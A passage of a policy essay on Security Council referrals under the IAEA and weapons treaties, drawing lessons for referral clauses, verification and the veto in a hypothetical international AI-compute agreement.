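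Iran removed the seals from its enrichment equipment in January 2006. On 4 February the Board voted by twenty-seven to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. China and Russia voted in favour, after agreeing with the Western powers that the Council would not act until March. Iran immediately stopped allowing the more intrusive inspections it had accepted voluntarily since 2003.

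The Council began with a presidential statement on 29 March that gave Iran thirty days to suspend enrichment. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium for the first time to the level used in power stations. In July the Council passed resolution 1696, which made suspension compulsory and set a deadline of 31 August. Qatar cast the only vote against. Iran let the deadline pass, and on 23 December 2006 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, its first sanctions on Iran. The sanctions came fifteen months after the finding of noncompliance and more than four years after the exiles' revelations.

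Resolution 1737 banned the supply to Iran of goods for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work and missiles, and froze the assets of people and companies in those programmes. In March 2007 the Council added a ban on Iranian arms exports, again unanimously (resolution 1747). In March 2008 it added travel bans and cargo inspections by fourteen votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining (resolution 1803). Resolution 1835 of September 2008 repeated the existing demands without adding penalties.

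The strongest sanctions came in June 2010. Resolution 1929 banned states from selling Iran tanks, warplanes and other heavy weapons, and banned Iran from work on ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. Twelve members voted for it. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated a partial deal with Iran, voted against, and Lebanon abstained. The majority had shrunk over the years as the penalties grew, but no permanent member had voted against any of the sanctions.

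Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. When the first sanctions arrived, it had about 330 centrifuges running in a pilot plant. By mid-2010 it had installed more than 8,000 at its main plant and begun enriching some uranium to 20%, well above what a power station needs and much closer to weapons grade. The IAEA was still investigating Iran's past activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes how the agency and Iran agreed in 2007 on a plan for answering the outstanding questions, and how those about possible military work stayed open for years. The agency delivered its final assessment of them in December 2015, ten years after the finding of noncompliance. The Council was able to impose sanctions without those answers because it relied on Iran's failure to suspend enrichment, which was easy to check.

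### Iraq, Romania, Libya and Syria

The other four cases were shorter, and in two of them the state had confessed.

| State | Noncompliance finding | Referral | Council response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991, after inspections following the Gulf War exposed secret enrichment | July 1991 | Resolution 707 of August 1991 condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure; broad sanctions over Kuwait were already in force |
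| Romania | June 1992, over a tiny amount of plutonium separated under the former dictatorship | June 1992, for information | None |
| Libya | March 2004, after it renounced its secret weapons programme | March 2004, for information | A presidential statement in April 2004 welcomed its decision |
| Syria | June 2011, over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007 | June 2011 | Private discussion in July 2011, with no action |

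Romania's new government had itself told the IAEA about the old experiment, and Libya was already handing over its equipment. In both cases the Board reported the noncompliance, as required, but made clear that it did not want anyone punished. This seems a useful practice, because a state is more likely to confess if a referral doesn't automatically bring sanctions.

Iraq is the only case in which inspectors had close to full power to search and destroy, and they had it because Iraq had just lost a war. Syria's case had the weakest outcome. By the time of the referral, the reactor building had been rubble for almost four years and Syria had cleared the site. China and Russia voted against the referral in the Board.

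The Board has also decided against referring some states. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to nearly weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of noncompliance. It had decent reasons to treat South Korea differently from Iran, since the quantity was minute and South Korea cooperated once the work came to light. But the decision allowed Iran and its supporters to argue that the Board applied double standards, and an AI board that excused an ally's unlicensed training run would later face the same accusation.

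### Iran again, from June 2025

By 2025 the Council's sanctions on Iran had been suspended for nine years under the 2015 nuclear deal. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance for the second time, by nineteen votes to three, with eleven abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure in the deal that restored the UN sanctions the following month, over Chinese and Russian objections.

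The referral took much longer, because the Board again left the timing open. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five Board meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 that ended without a report to the Council. The four governments said the Board was obliged to report but had deferred doing so to give Iran time to change course. They conceded that the delay had not improved Iran's cooperation.

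In November 2025 the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium and the bombed sites, by nineteen votes to three with twelve abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). War broke out again on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. In June the Board repeated its finding by twenty-one votes to three, with ten abstentions, and in September it finally referred Iran by twenty-three to three. Support grew with each vote, but China and Russia opposed all three resolutions, although both had voted to refer Iran in 2006.

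Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that there was no basis for a referral because the supposed violations resulted from the bombing, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The bombing can't account for the original finding, which came before it and concerned uranium traces from years earlier. His argument is stronger against the complaint that inspectors can't enter the damaged sites. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that safe access was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the Western governments replied in November that the director general had repeatedly found no technical obstacle.

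The Council has done almost nothing in response so far. On 17 September, eight days after the referral, China and Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the panel of experts on the revived Iran sanctions, though eleven members supported it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Both countries maintain that those sanctions expired in October 2025. The dispute had stopped the Council from appointing a chair for the sanctions committee even before the referral, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, given the two vetoes.

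Murphy reported that by 19 November, inspectors had visited only one Iranian site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cited Grossi's warning that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where the material is. Any settlement looks more likely to come from talks between Washington and Tehran. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that these were quietly under way in early November.

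### How much could AI change in fifteen months?

Iran's first case is a fairly favorable test of the Council's speed, because no permanent member voted against the finding, the referral or the sanctions, yet it took fifteen months to get from the finding to resolution 1737. For comparison, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the AI evaluator METR, estimate that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly software work.

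If the time horizon of the best models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 4.2 times in the fifteen months between a finding and the first sanctions, a roughly eighteenfold increase. In November 2026 the longest horizon METR measured for a public model was about 27 hours, or a few days of full-time human work. Eighteen times that is 486 hours, or about twelve weeks.

A small error in the doubling time would change the estimate, but the point would still hold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons were much less certain. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10% in either direction, the rise over fifteen months would be between fourteenfold and twenty-fivefold.

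An eighteenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model eighteen times as dangerous or as capable in general, and nobody has a scale for measuring either. A model that can finish longer programming jobs may be no better at designing a pathogen, and a small gain in some other skill could matter far more. The trend also doesn't show what a single offender could do, because it follows the best public models in a field where several rich companies compete. Norland might have a few thousand smuggled chips and no way to get more.

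The trend may also not hold under an AI agreement, because METR measured progress without one. If a treaty limited large training runs and most states obeyed it, the lawful frontier would presumably advance more slowly, and Norland would have fewer published advances to copy. But a state that cheated would gain more from each month of delay, because everyone else would be making little or no progress.

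The fifteen months were also largely a choice. Governments spent most of that time offering Iran chances to stop, and they had time to do so. Iran had no centrifuges enriching uranium at the date of the finding and only two small groups of them when the sanctions came, and most estimates still put it years from producing a bomb. The Council has acted within days when its members agreed that the matter was urgent, as it did after North Korea's first test. So the Council isn't necessarily too slow for AI, but its usual sequence of a finding, a grace period, a statement, a deadline and then modest sanctions would probably be too slow for a training run that takes three months. The limits could also be out of date by the time the Council enforced them.

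### Were the referrals worth making?

The clearest gain was legal. Until July 2006 Iran could say that its promise to suspend enrichment was voluntary, which was true, and that the Board could only ask it to stop. Once the Council adopted resolution 1696, continuing to enrich breached a binding order. Many governments that wanted to go further pointed to that order and to the Board's votes. The European Union and several Asian countries used resolution 1929 to help justify much harsher sanctions of their own, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013. Russia and China complained about these extra sanctions, but both had voted for the resolution.

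Supporters and sceptics of sanctions disagree about whether this pressure produced the 2015 deal. Supporters note that Iran accepted strict limits only after its oil income had collapsed. Sceptics reply that Iran had kept adding centrifuges through years of sanctions, and that the talks succeeded once the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. Both the sanctions and the American concession probably mattered. The most painful sanctions were American and European, so the Council mostly helped by making them look less like a dispute between Iran and the West alone.

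A referral can also lead a government to restrict inspectors' access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT when the Board pressed for access in 1993, and left the IAEA when the Board cut its assistance in 1994. Iran reduced access within days of the 2006 referral. The effect of the Board's 2025 finding on Iran can't be separated from the effect of the bombing. But an accused government can usually retaliate by denying access, and the agency then knows less about the programme than it did before the referral. This might matter even more for AI, since a whole training run could take place during a few months without inspectors.

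Referral failed most clearly with North Korea, which built, tested and kept nuclear weapons despite two referrals and ten sanctions resolutions. No one has shown that Iran has built a nuclear weapon, but the 2006 referral didn't stop it from enriching uranium, and the 2026 referral has not restored inspections.

This record somewhat understates how well the system works, because the Council mostly receives cases that everything else has failed to settle. It leaves out states that quietly corrected a breach and states that never tried to cheat because they feared being caught. It also covers only six states, two of which volunteered their own violations, so nobody can calculate how often referral works. I put more weight on the narrower pattern in the two long cases, where the Council increased the penalties for cheating but did not make a determined government give up what it wanted.

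Some governments have not waited for the Council. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, before the IAEA had opened a case, and attacked Iran in 2025, a day after the IAEA Board's finding and fifteen months before the referral. Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext, although Israel had clearly prepared the attack long before the vote. A government that believed a rival's AI training run would finish in weeks would have a stronger reason to act alone than Israel had in either case. A data centre is also an easier target than a uranium plant inside a mountain.

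## What would a referral clause for an AI agency have to say?

Iran's second referral took fifteen months partly because the IAEA's Board could choose when to send it. An AI agreement could give its board less discretion. A referral clause can settle who sends a case to the Security Council, how soon and with what evidence, though it can't make the Council act. The chemical and biological weapons treaties already have such clauses. Several proposals for governing AI mention referral, mostly in a sentence or two.

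### The chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose governing bodies can send a case to the Council. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, so its members complain to the Council themselves. That convention had 190 members in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

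| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who refers | The Executive Council of 41 states, or the Conference of all members | Any member state |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of all Executive Council members, or two-thirds of those voting in the Conference | None |
| Duty or option | Duty, in cases of "particular gravity" | Option |
| What to send | "Relevant information and conclusions" | "All possible evidence" |
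| Deadline | None | None |
| Recipients | Security Council and General Assembly | Security Council |

The chemical treaty has two referral clauses. Article XII.4 requires the Conference to report grave cases, but the Conference normally meets once a year, so Article VIII.36 requires the smaller Executive Council to report a case directly if it is both grave and urgent. Both articles use the word "shall", but the duty is less strict than the word suggests because the same bodies decide which cases are grave.

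The treaty is much more exact about inspections. If one member demands a surprise inspection of another, the Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. The inspectors must deliver their final report within thirty days of finishing, but the treaty sets no deadline for telling the Security Council what they found.

Article VI of the biological weapons treaty is two short paragraphs. A member that finds another in breach may complain to the Council, and every member must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The article does not define sufficient evidence or explain how an investigation would work. During the negotiations there was a suggestion that the permanent members give up their veto over such investigations, but it was not adopted.

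### Russia's complaint of 2022

No state used Article VI until October 2022, forty-seven years after the treaty took effect. Russia, a permanent member, was the first, and it accused two states, including the United States, another permanent member. Russia had claimed since March, soon after it invaded Ukraine, that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no such programme. Russia then used the treaty's consultation procedure, and 89 states met in Geneva in September without reaching a consensus.

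On 24 October Russia wrote to the Council's president that Ukraine and the United States had not provided the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). The 309-page file included the material from Russia's earlier press conferences and Council appearances, as Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) describes. Russia submitted a draft resolution with it to set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would report by 30 November. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would investigate.

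The Council voted on 2 November, and only China joined Russia in favour. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if nobody had a veto. The meeting took forty-two minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022).

Several countries that abstained explained what they thought was missing. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI calls for, and that twenty-eight days was not a realistic deadline for setting up a commission and getting its report. Norway found mostly Russia's own assertions in the annexes, and called it "deeply problematic" that the accuser had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Ghana wanted a compelling prima facie case before any formal investigation, and the United Arab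 Emirates wanted the Council to agree first on what should trigger the article and how to apply it. India and Brazil asked for a binding verification system, which states had nearly completed in 2001 before the United States rejected the draft.

China argued that Russia's questions had gone unanswered in Geneva and that a fair investigation could settle them. This is a reasonable argument for investigating accusations in general, but no other Council member was persuaded to vote for this investigation.

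The vote is weak evidence of how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint, because several members thought the accusation was baseless and Russia was at war with one of the accused. The abstainers' objections are more useful, because an AI agreement that copied Article VI would have the same gaps. It would also gain little, since any UN member can already take a dispute to the Council. The main thing Article VI adds is a duty to cooperate with an investigation, which the Council must first agree to start.

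### What the AI proposals provide

Of five relevant proposals, only the earliest would clearly send cases to the Security Council. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Article II.5 requires each member to report to the Council any individual or group it suspects of developing "highly dangerous" AI, and no board screens the reports.

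That duty would be hard to apply. The draft doesn't define "highly dangerous" or mention the veto, and it leaves the creation of an agency to later negotiations. Its wording fits a rogue company or a criminal group better than a government project, which the government itself would have to report.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closer to the IAEA's sequence. Gomes argues for governing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, through controls built into chips rather than limits on release. A first violation would bring mandatory corrections and closer monitoring. If the violation continued, the offender would lose its certification and with it some access to the approved computing infrastructure. Serious or repeated violations would go to "a multilateral enforcement body", a step modelled on the IAEA Board's reports to the Council. Gomes does not say whether that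 body would be the Security Council or how it would vote, and so avoids the problem of the veto, which any real agreement would have to address.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) designs a "pause button" for large training runs. It describes escalation to the Council as part of the nuclear and chemical systems, again without discussing the veto there. For AI, it instead proposes penalties in which the authorities would revoke the licences that chips need to keep running, chips would disable themselves, and governments would restrict trade. Many of the paper's mechanisms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has also drafted AI treaties.

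*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an agency but does not include referral in the plan. States without the agency's certification would be unable to import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. The penalty might well work against Norland, but it would do little to the United States, which could hardly be cut off from chips that its own companies design.

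*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI governance include some protection against this. But the paper is mostly about universities and research funders, and it describes Council sanctions as automatic, although those on North Korea and Iran were not.

### Who decides, and by what majority?

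A drafter's first decision is probably whether diplomats should vote on a referral at all. If they do, the treatment of abstentions can matter more than the size of the majority. If the IAEA's thirty-five-member Board had needed two-thirds of all its members, or twenty-four votes, as under the chemical treaty's rule, it would still have referred North Korea in 1993 and 2003, and Iran in 2006. The findings against Iran in 2005 and 2025 and against Syria in 2011 would have failed, and the referral of Iran in September 2026 would have fallen one vote short. All of these resolutions would have passed if the rule had been two-thirds of those voting for or against. This is only a rough test, because some governments might have voted differently under another rule, but it suggests that a clause should not count an abstention as a vote against.

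A stricter clause could borrow the chemical treaty's rule for surprise inspections and send the director general's report to the Council unless a large majority of the board votes to stop it. A few allies could then no longer protect a state by abstaining or asking for more time. But the board would lose the kind of discretion that the IAEA Board used sensibly with South Korea, and states might be less willing to admit old violations. The board could keep some discretion by attaching a recommendation to the report, as the IAEA Board in effect did when it reported Romania and Libya for information only.

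### What should trigger a referral?

In 2022, Norway, Ghana and Mexico all wanted some minimum of evidence, but the treaty set none. An AI agreement could set part of that minimum as a number of chips. The agreement might, for example, require a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, so about 3,200 of these chips could reach the limit in ninety days. Under Miotti's limit of 10²⁴, about 320 would be enough.

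The IAEA uses a comparable figure, eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. That figure has been stable for decades, but the number of chips would need regular revision, because newer chips are several times faster than the H100 and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The clause should therefore leave the number of chips to a technical annex that the board can amend without renegotiating the treaty.

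A chip count won't help if the agency can't enter the building where the chips are kept. Gomes lists four grounds for closer scrutiny: unusual patterns of computing, credible reports from outsiders, missing compliance reports and runs above an agreed size. A drafter could add refusal of access as a fifth ground and allow referral if a case remains unresolved after a fixed period. Otherwise, a state with something to hide would have an incentive to refuse all inspections.

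There is also a serious case against treating "unable to verify" as sufficient grounds for referral. In early 2003 UN inspectors reported that they could not account for some of Iraq's old chemical and biological weapons. The United States and Britain cited those gaps in arguing for an invasion, but nobody found the stockpiles afterwards. A government may also keep inspectors out of a data centre because it does military work there that has nothing to do with the treaty. The agency could still refer unverified cases, but it should label them clearly so that nobody can present a missing record as a proven violation.

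### Deadlines, secrets and recipients

The deadline should depend on how long the forbidden activity takes. If a training run can finish in ninety days, an agency that spends sixty days asking for records has mostly failed. The chemical treaty's twelve-hour rule suggests that states will accept short deadlines, at least on paper. But very short deadlines would lead to mistakes and give the accused too little time to produce records that may clear it.

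Deciding what to send is harder. The agency's file might contain a company's training methods, the layout of a military site or the name of an employee who tipped off the inspectors. All of it would go to fifteen governments, some of them competitors of the accused. The Council faced a similar problem in December 2002, when Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The permanent members received the full text, and the elected members later got a version edited to remove parts that might help somebody build a weapon. If the Council did the same with an AI file, the United States and China would get the technical details of a rival's model, while the elected members, whose votes a resolution also needs, would have less evidence to judge.

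It would be better to collect fewer secrets in the first place. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. He recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. Gomes favours cryptographic proofs, which could show that a run stayed under a limit without revealing the model, but concedes that applying them on this scale is still a research problem. Even a perfect proof would cover only declared chips.

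Requiring the agency to notify the General Assembly as well is an easier choice. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's statute both require this, it takes almost no effort, and every UN member would receive the case even if the Security Council did not act.

### A sample clause, and one case

A clause that made these choices might read as follows:

1. If a member does not provide the access or records that the agency requests within five days, or if the agency finds an undeclared cluster able to exceed the licensing limit within ninety days, the director general shall report to the board within two days.
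2. Seven days after the board receives the report, the director general shall send it to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all members, unless two-thirds of the board's members vote to withhold it. The member concerned may not vote.
3. The report shall separate what the agency has found from what it could not verify, and shall include the member's reply. Sensitive technical details shall go in a sealed annex, which all Security Council members may read on equal terms. The agency shall not disclose its informants.
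4. The board may attach a finding of noncompliance or a recommendation, including a recommendation that the Council take no action.
5. Members of the agency that sit on the Security Council shall request a meeting within three days of receiving the report.

In the Norland example, the agency compares chipmakers' delivery records with Norland's inventory and finds that 4,000 H100s are missing. An electrician then tells it about new cooling equipment in a closed aluminium smelter. Satellites and electricity records would probably not have revealed the site, because 4,000 chips and their cooling need only about six megawatts, and a smelter's grid connection can carry hundreds. The director general asks to see the building, which starts the five-day period.

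Norland offers a tour of the offices but not of the main hall, which it says contains machines for rendering films. On day seven the director general reports to the board. One of Norland's allies proposes giving it another month and moves to withhold the report. The motion needs twenty-four of the board's thirty-five votes and gets eleven.

On day fourteen the director general writes to the president of the Security Council, an office that rotates monthly among the members, and sends a copy to the General Assembly. The director general reports that 4,000 chips are unaccounted for, that Norland has refused access to the hall, and that the agency does not know whether anybody is training a model there. The letter includes Norland's denial. The agency's members on the Council must request a meeting by day seventeen.

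At the speed assumed earlier, 4,000 chips take about seventy-two days to reach the limit. If the run began three weeks before the agency asked for access, it is almost half finished when the letter arrives, and the Council has about five weeks to stop it.

Norland could exploit the clause by admitting the inspectors on day five, after moving the chips to another building, or by handing over records in small batches and arguing that it was cooperating. The agreement would have to define "access" precisely and specify that a partial reply does not restart the clock. If the smelter really is rendering films, Norland will have had to answer to the Council for keeping its business private, which may make other states more reluctant to join.

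The United States and China would probably object most to the second paragraph. Neither need fear sanctions, but they could not stop an official letter about their own data centres. They might accept a clause that sends a report forward only if a majority of those voting approves it, which is close to the IAEA's rule. That version would be slower and easier to obstruct, but an agreement without the two countries would leave out most of the computing power it was meant to limit.

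## How does the veto work, and what does it mean for the leading AI states?

Under the sample clause, a report about a hidden cluster in Texas or Inner Mongolia would reach the Security Council as quickly as one about Norland's smelter. What the Council could do next depends on Article 27 of the UN Charter, which never uses the word "veto". Each of the fifteen members has one vote, and procedural decisions need nine. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", according to the text in the United Nations' *Voting System*. The article also requires members to abstain from some votes on disputes they are party to.

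The Council takes "concurring votes" to mean that no permanent member has voted against the draft. A draft can therefore fail even if nearly every member supports it. In June 2025 the ten elected members proposed a resolution demanding a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Fourteen members voted for it, but the United States defeated it by voting against, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire* (2025).

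A draft can also pass with far less support. *Security Council resolution 275 (1969)*, on Portuguese military operations against Guinea, received nine votes in favour and none against, with six members abstaining, including four of the five permanent ones. In 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East peace conference without any permanent member voting for it, as Sievers and Daws (2020), who wrote a handbook on Council procedure, note in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*.

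A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft received enough votes in favour to pass, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). Russia's proposed commission on biological weapons received only two votes in favour in 2022, so by that rule nobody vetoed it. Any seven members can defeat a draft by voting against it or abstaining, so a permanent member doesn't need its veto if six others also decline to support the draft.

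### Why an abstention doesn't block a resolution

Article 27 reads as if all five permanent members must vote in favour, and the five gave the same impression in 1945. Almost at once, however, the Council began adopting decisions on which a permanent member had abstained. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate told the Council that his vote against a draft on Spain would make its adoption impossible, so he would abstain. The Council declared the draft adopted. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of the early votes, lists 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member abstained.

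South Africa later challenged this practice. The Council had asked the International Court of Justice about South Africa's occupation of Namibia, and South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971). It found that Council members had for years consistently interpreted abstention as not blocking a resolution, and that the UN's membership had generally accepted this. The Court said that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution "has only to cast a negative vote".

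A permanent member can't block a resolution by staying away either. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January to August 1950 because China's seat still belonged to the Nationalist government, which had lost the civil war and fled to Taiwan. During the boycott, North Korea invaded South Korea, and the Council recommended that UN members help the South. The Soviet Union called the decision illegal, but the other Council members treated its absence as an abstention.

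A resolution on Norland would therefore need the United States and China to tolerate it, but not to vote for it. A government can let sanctions pass by abstaining, and still tell its partners that it didn't vote for them. China did something like this in 1993, when it abstained on the Council's first resolution about North Korea's nuclear programme.

### Meetings, investigations and the double veto

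No permanent member can veto a procedural decision, such as putting a subject on the agenda or inviting someone to speak. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) describes dozens of these votes, most of them about whether a meeting should go ahead. On 31 January 2022, just over three weeks before invading Ukraine, Russia tried to stop a public meeting about its troops on the border. Ten members voted to hold the meeting, only Russia and China voted against, and it took place.

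These votes still need nine members in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a "no". In 2018 Russia and China objected to a briefing on Syria by the UN's human rights chief. Only eight members voted to hear him, so he spoke at a hastily arranged informal meeting instead. The head of an AI agency could be blocked in the same way from presenting a report on an American or Chinese data centre.

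Investigations are harder to classify. In June 1945, at the San Francisco conference that completed the Charter, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China issued a joint statement on voting, which France later supported. They accepted that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. But they wanted the veto to cover investigations, because an investigation could start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. They also held that a permanent member could veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. This allows a double veto, in which a permanent member first votes against treating a proposal as procedural and then vetoes the proposal itself.

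The Soviet Union used a double veto in 1948, after other members proposed a sub-committee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. Procedural decisions can't be vetoed, and eight of the Council's eleven members at the time voted to treat the proposal as procedural. The Soviet Union voted against, and the Council's French president ruled that its vote was enough to make the proposal non-procedural. The Soviet Union then vetoed the sub-committee, which had nine votes in favour.

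The double veto failed two years later. The Nationalist government in Taiwan tried to stop the Council from inviting its communist rivals in Beijing to a discussion about Taiwan. The Council's British president ruled that the invitation was procedural, despite the Nationalist delegate's "no", and put the delegate's objection to a vote. No member voted for or against the objection, or abstained, so the ruling stood.

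In 1959 another Council president overrode Soviet objections, and the Council set up a sub-committee to inquire into fighting in Laos. Sievers and Daws (2015) conclude in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, an article on choosing the Secretary-General, that this case leaves the double veto's current validity uncertain. If members proposed an inquiry into an American or Chinese training run, each side could cite a precedent. The result might depend on which country held the Council's rotating presidency that month.

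### Drafts that never reach a vote

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes against 264 drafts and amendments, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 21 and France 18. Neither France nor Britain has used its veto since 1989.

These figures leave out drafts that sponsors weakened or abandoned because they expected a veto. Diplomats call this a hidden or pocket veto. Security Council Report explains that it is hard to document because a written record exists only if someone circulates the draft as a Council document, and sponsors mostly do that when they expect the draft to pass. Threats of a veto, open or implied, helped to prevent serious action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Occasionally, sponsors put a doomed draft to a vote to make a rival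 veto it in public. Russia has complained that many vetoes result from "a tactical struggle" of this kind.

A case against the United States or China would probably end without a vote. Other members would ask in private whether a draft had any chance, hear that it didn't, and give up, so the accused government would never have to defend a veto. The threat of a veto could also weaken a resolution on Norland. For example, an elected member might want to cut off Norland's access to rented computing as well as its chip supply, then drop the computing ban after an American diplomat objected on behalf of American cloud companies. The final vote could then be unanimous, and the public record would not mention the threat.

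### The duty to abstain

Article 27 limits the veto in one way. It says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), which encourages states to settle local disputes through regional organisations. Under these provisions the Council can investigate a dispute or recommend a way to settle it.

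A country's duty to abstain from voting on a dispute to which it is a party doesn't extend to decisions under Chapter VII, such as sanctions. The United States could therefore vote against sanctions on itself without breaking any rule. This exception was a compromise between Britain, which had argued in 1944 that no country should vote on its own disputes, and the Soviet Union, which wanted a veto without exceptions.

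Even within Chapter VI, members have largely stopped observing the duty. Security Council Report cites eight cases in which members obeyed it between 1946 and 1951. Britain did so three times, once in a case about mines that had damaged its warships off Albania. One scholar found sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Compliance has been extremely rare since 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

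When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no other Council member mentioned the rule. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have worried that someone would apply it to them next. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more governments have called for the Council to enforce the rule.

A permanent member that wants to vote anyway can make several arguments. In the Namibia opinion, the Court held that the duty to abstain applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and who the parties are. The Council had listed Namibia as a "situation", so nobody had to abstain. It is also unclear whether a permanent member can veto the Council's determination. The Council faced that question in 1946 and decided not to vote on it.

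If China accused the United States of a secret training run, both would be parties to the dispute and both should abstain from a Chapter VI vote, so a resolution would need nine votes from the other thirteen members. But if the agency brought the case, there might be no other state in dispute with the United States. The drafters of an AI treaty could try to prevent this by declaring that any breach creates a dispute with every other member of the treaty. Then every Council member that had joined the treaty would have to abstain, and there might not be nine left to vote.

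### Why the powers insisted on a veto

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave every member of its council a veto. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed that only the permanent members of the new Security Council could block a decision alone. At the San Francisco conference, their governments argued that this would make the Council easier to operate than the League's.

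Smaller states objected that a veto for five countries violated the equality of nations, and that naming those countries in the Charter would prevent the UN from adapting as power shifted. Many particularly disliked a veto over the peaceful settlement of disputes. The great powers would not give way. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told the other delegates that if they defeated the veto, they would have to report at home that they had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy.

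There were two main reasons for this position. First, the United States needed Senate approval to join, and President Truman later wrote that the Senate would have rejected any arrangement without a veto. Second, a Council that could send armies against the United States or the Soviet Union by majority vote could start another world war. The great powers would also have had to supply most of the troops, and in their joint statement they said they could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of "a decision in which they had not concurred".

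Defenders of the veto can point out that every major power belongs to the UN today and that the Council has never ordered its members into a war against one of them. Russia also argues that the veto makes members look for compromises.

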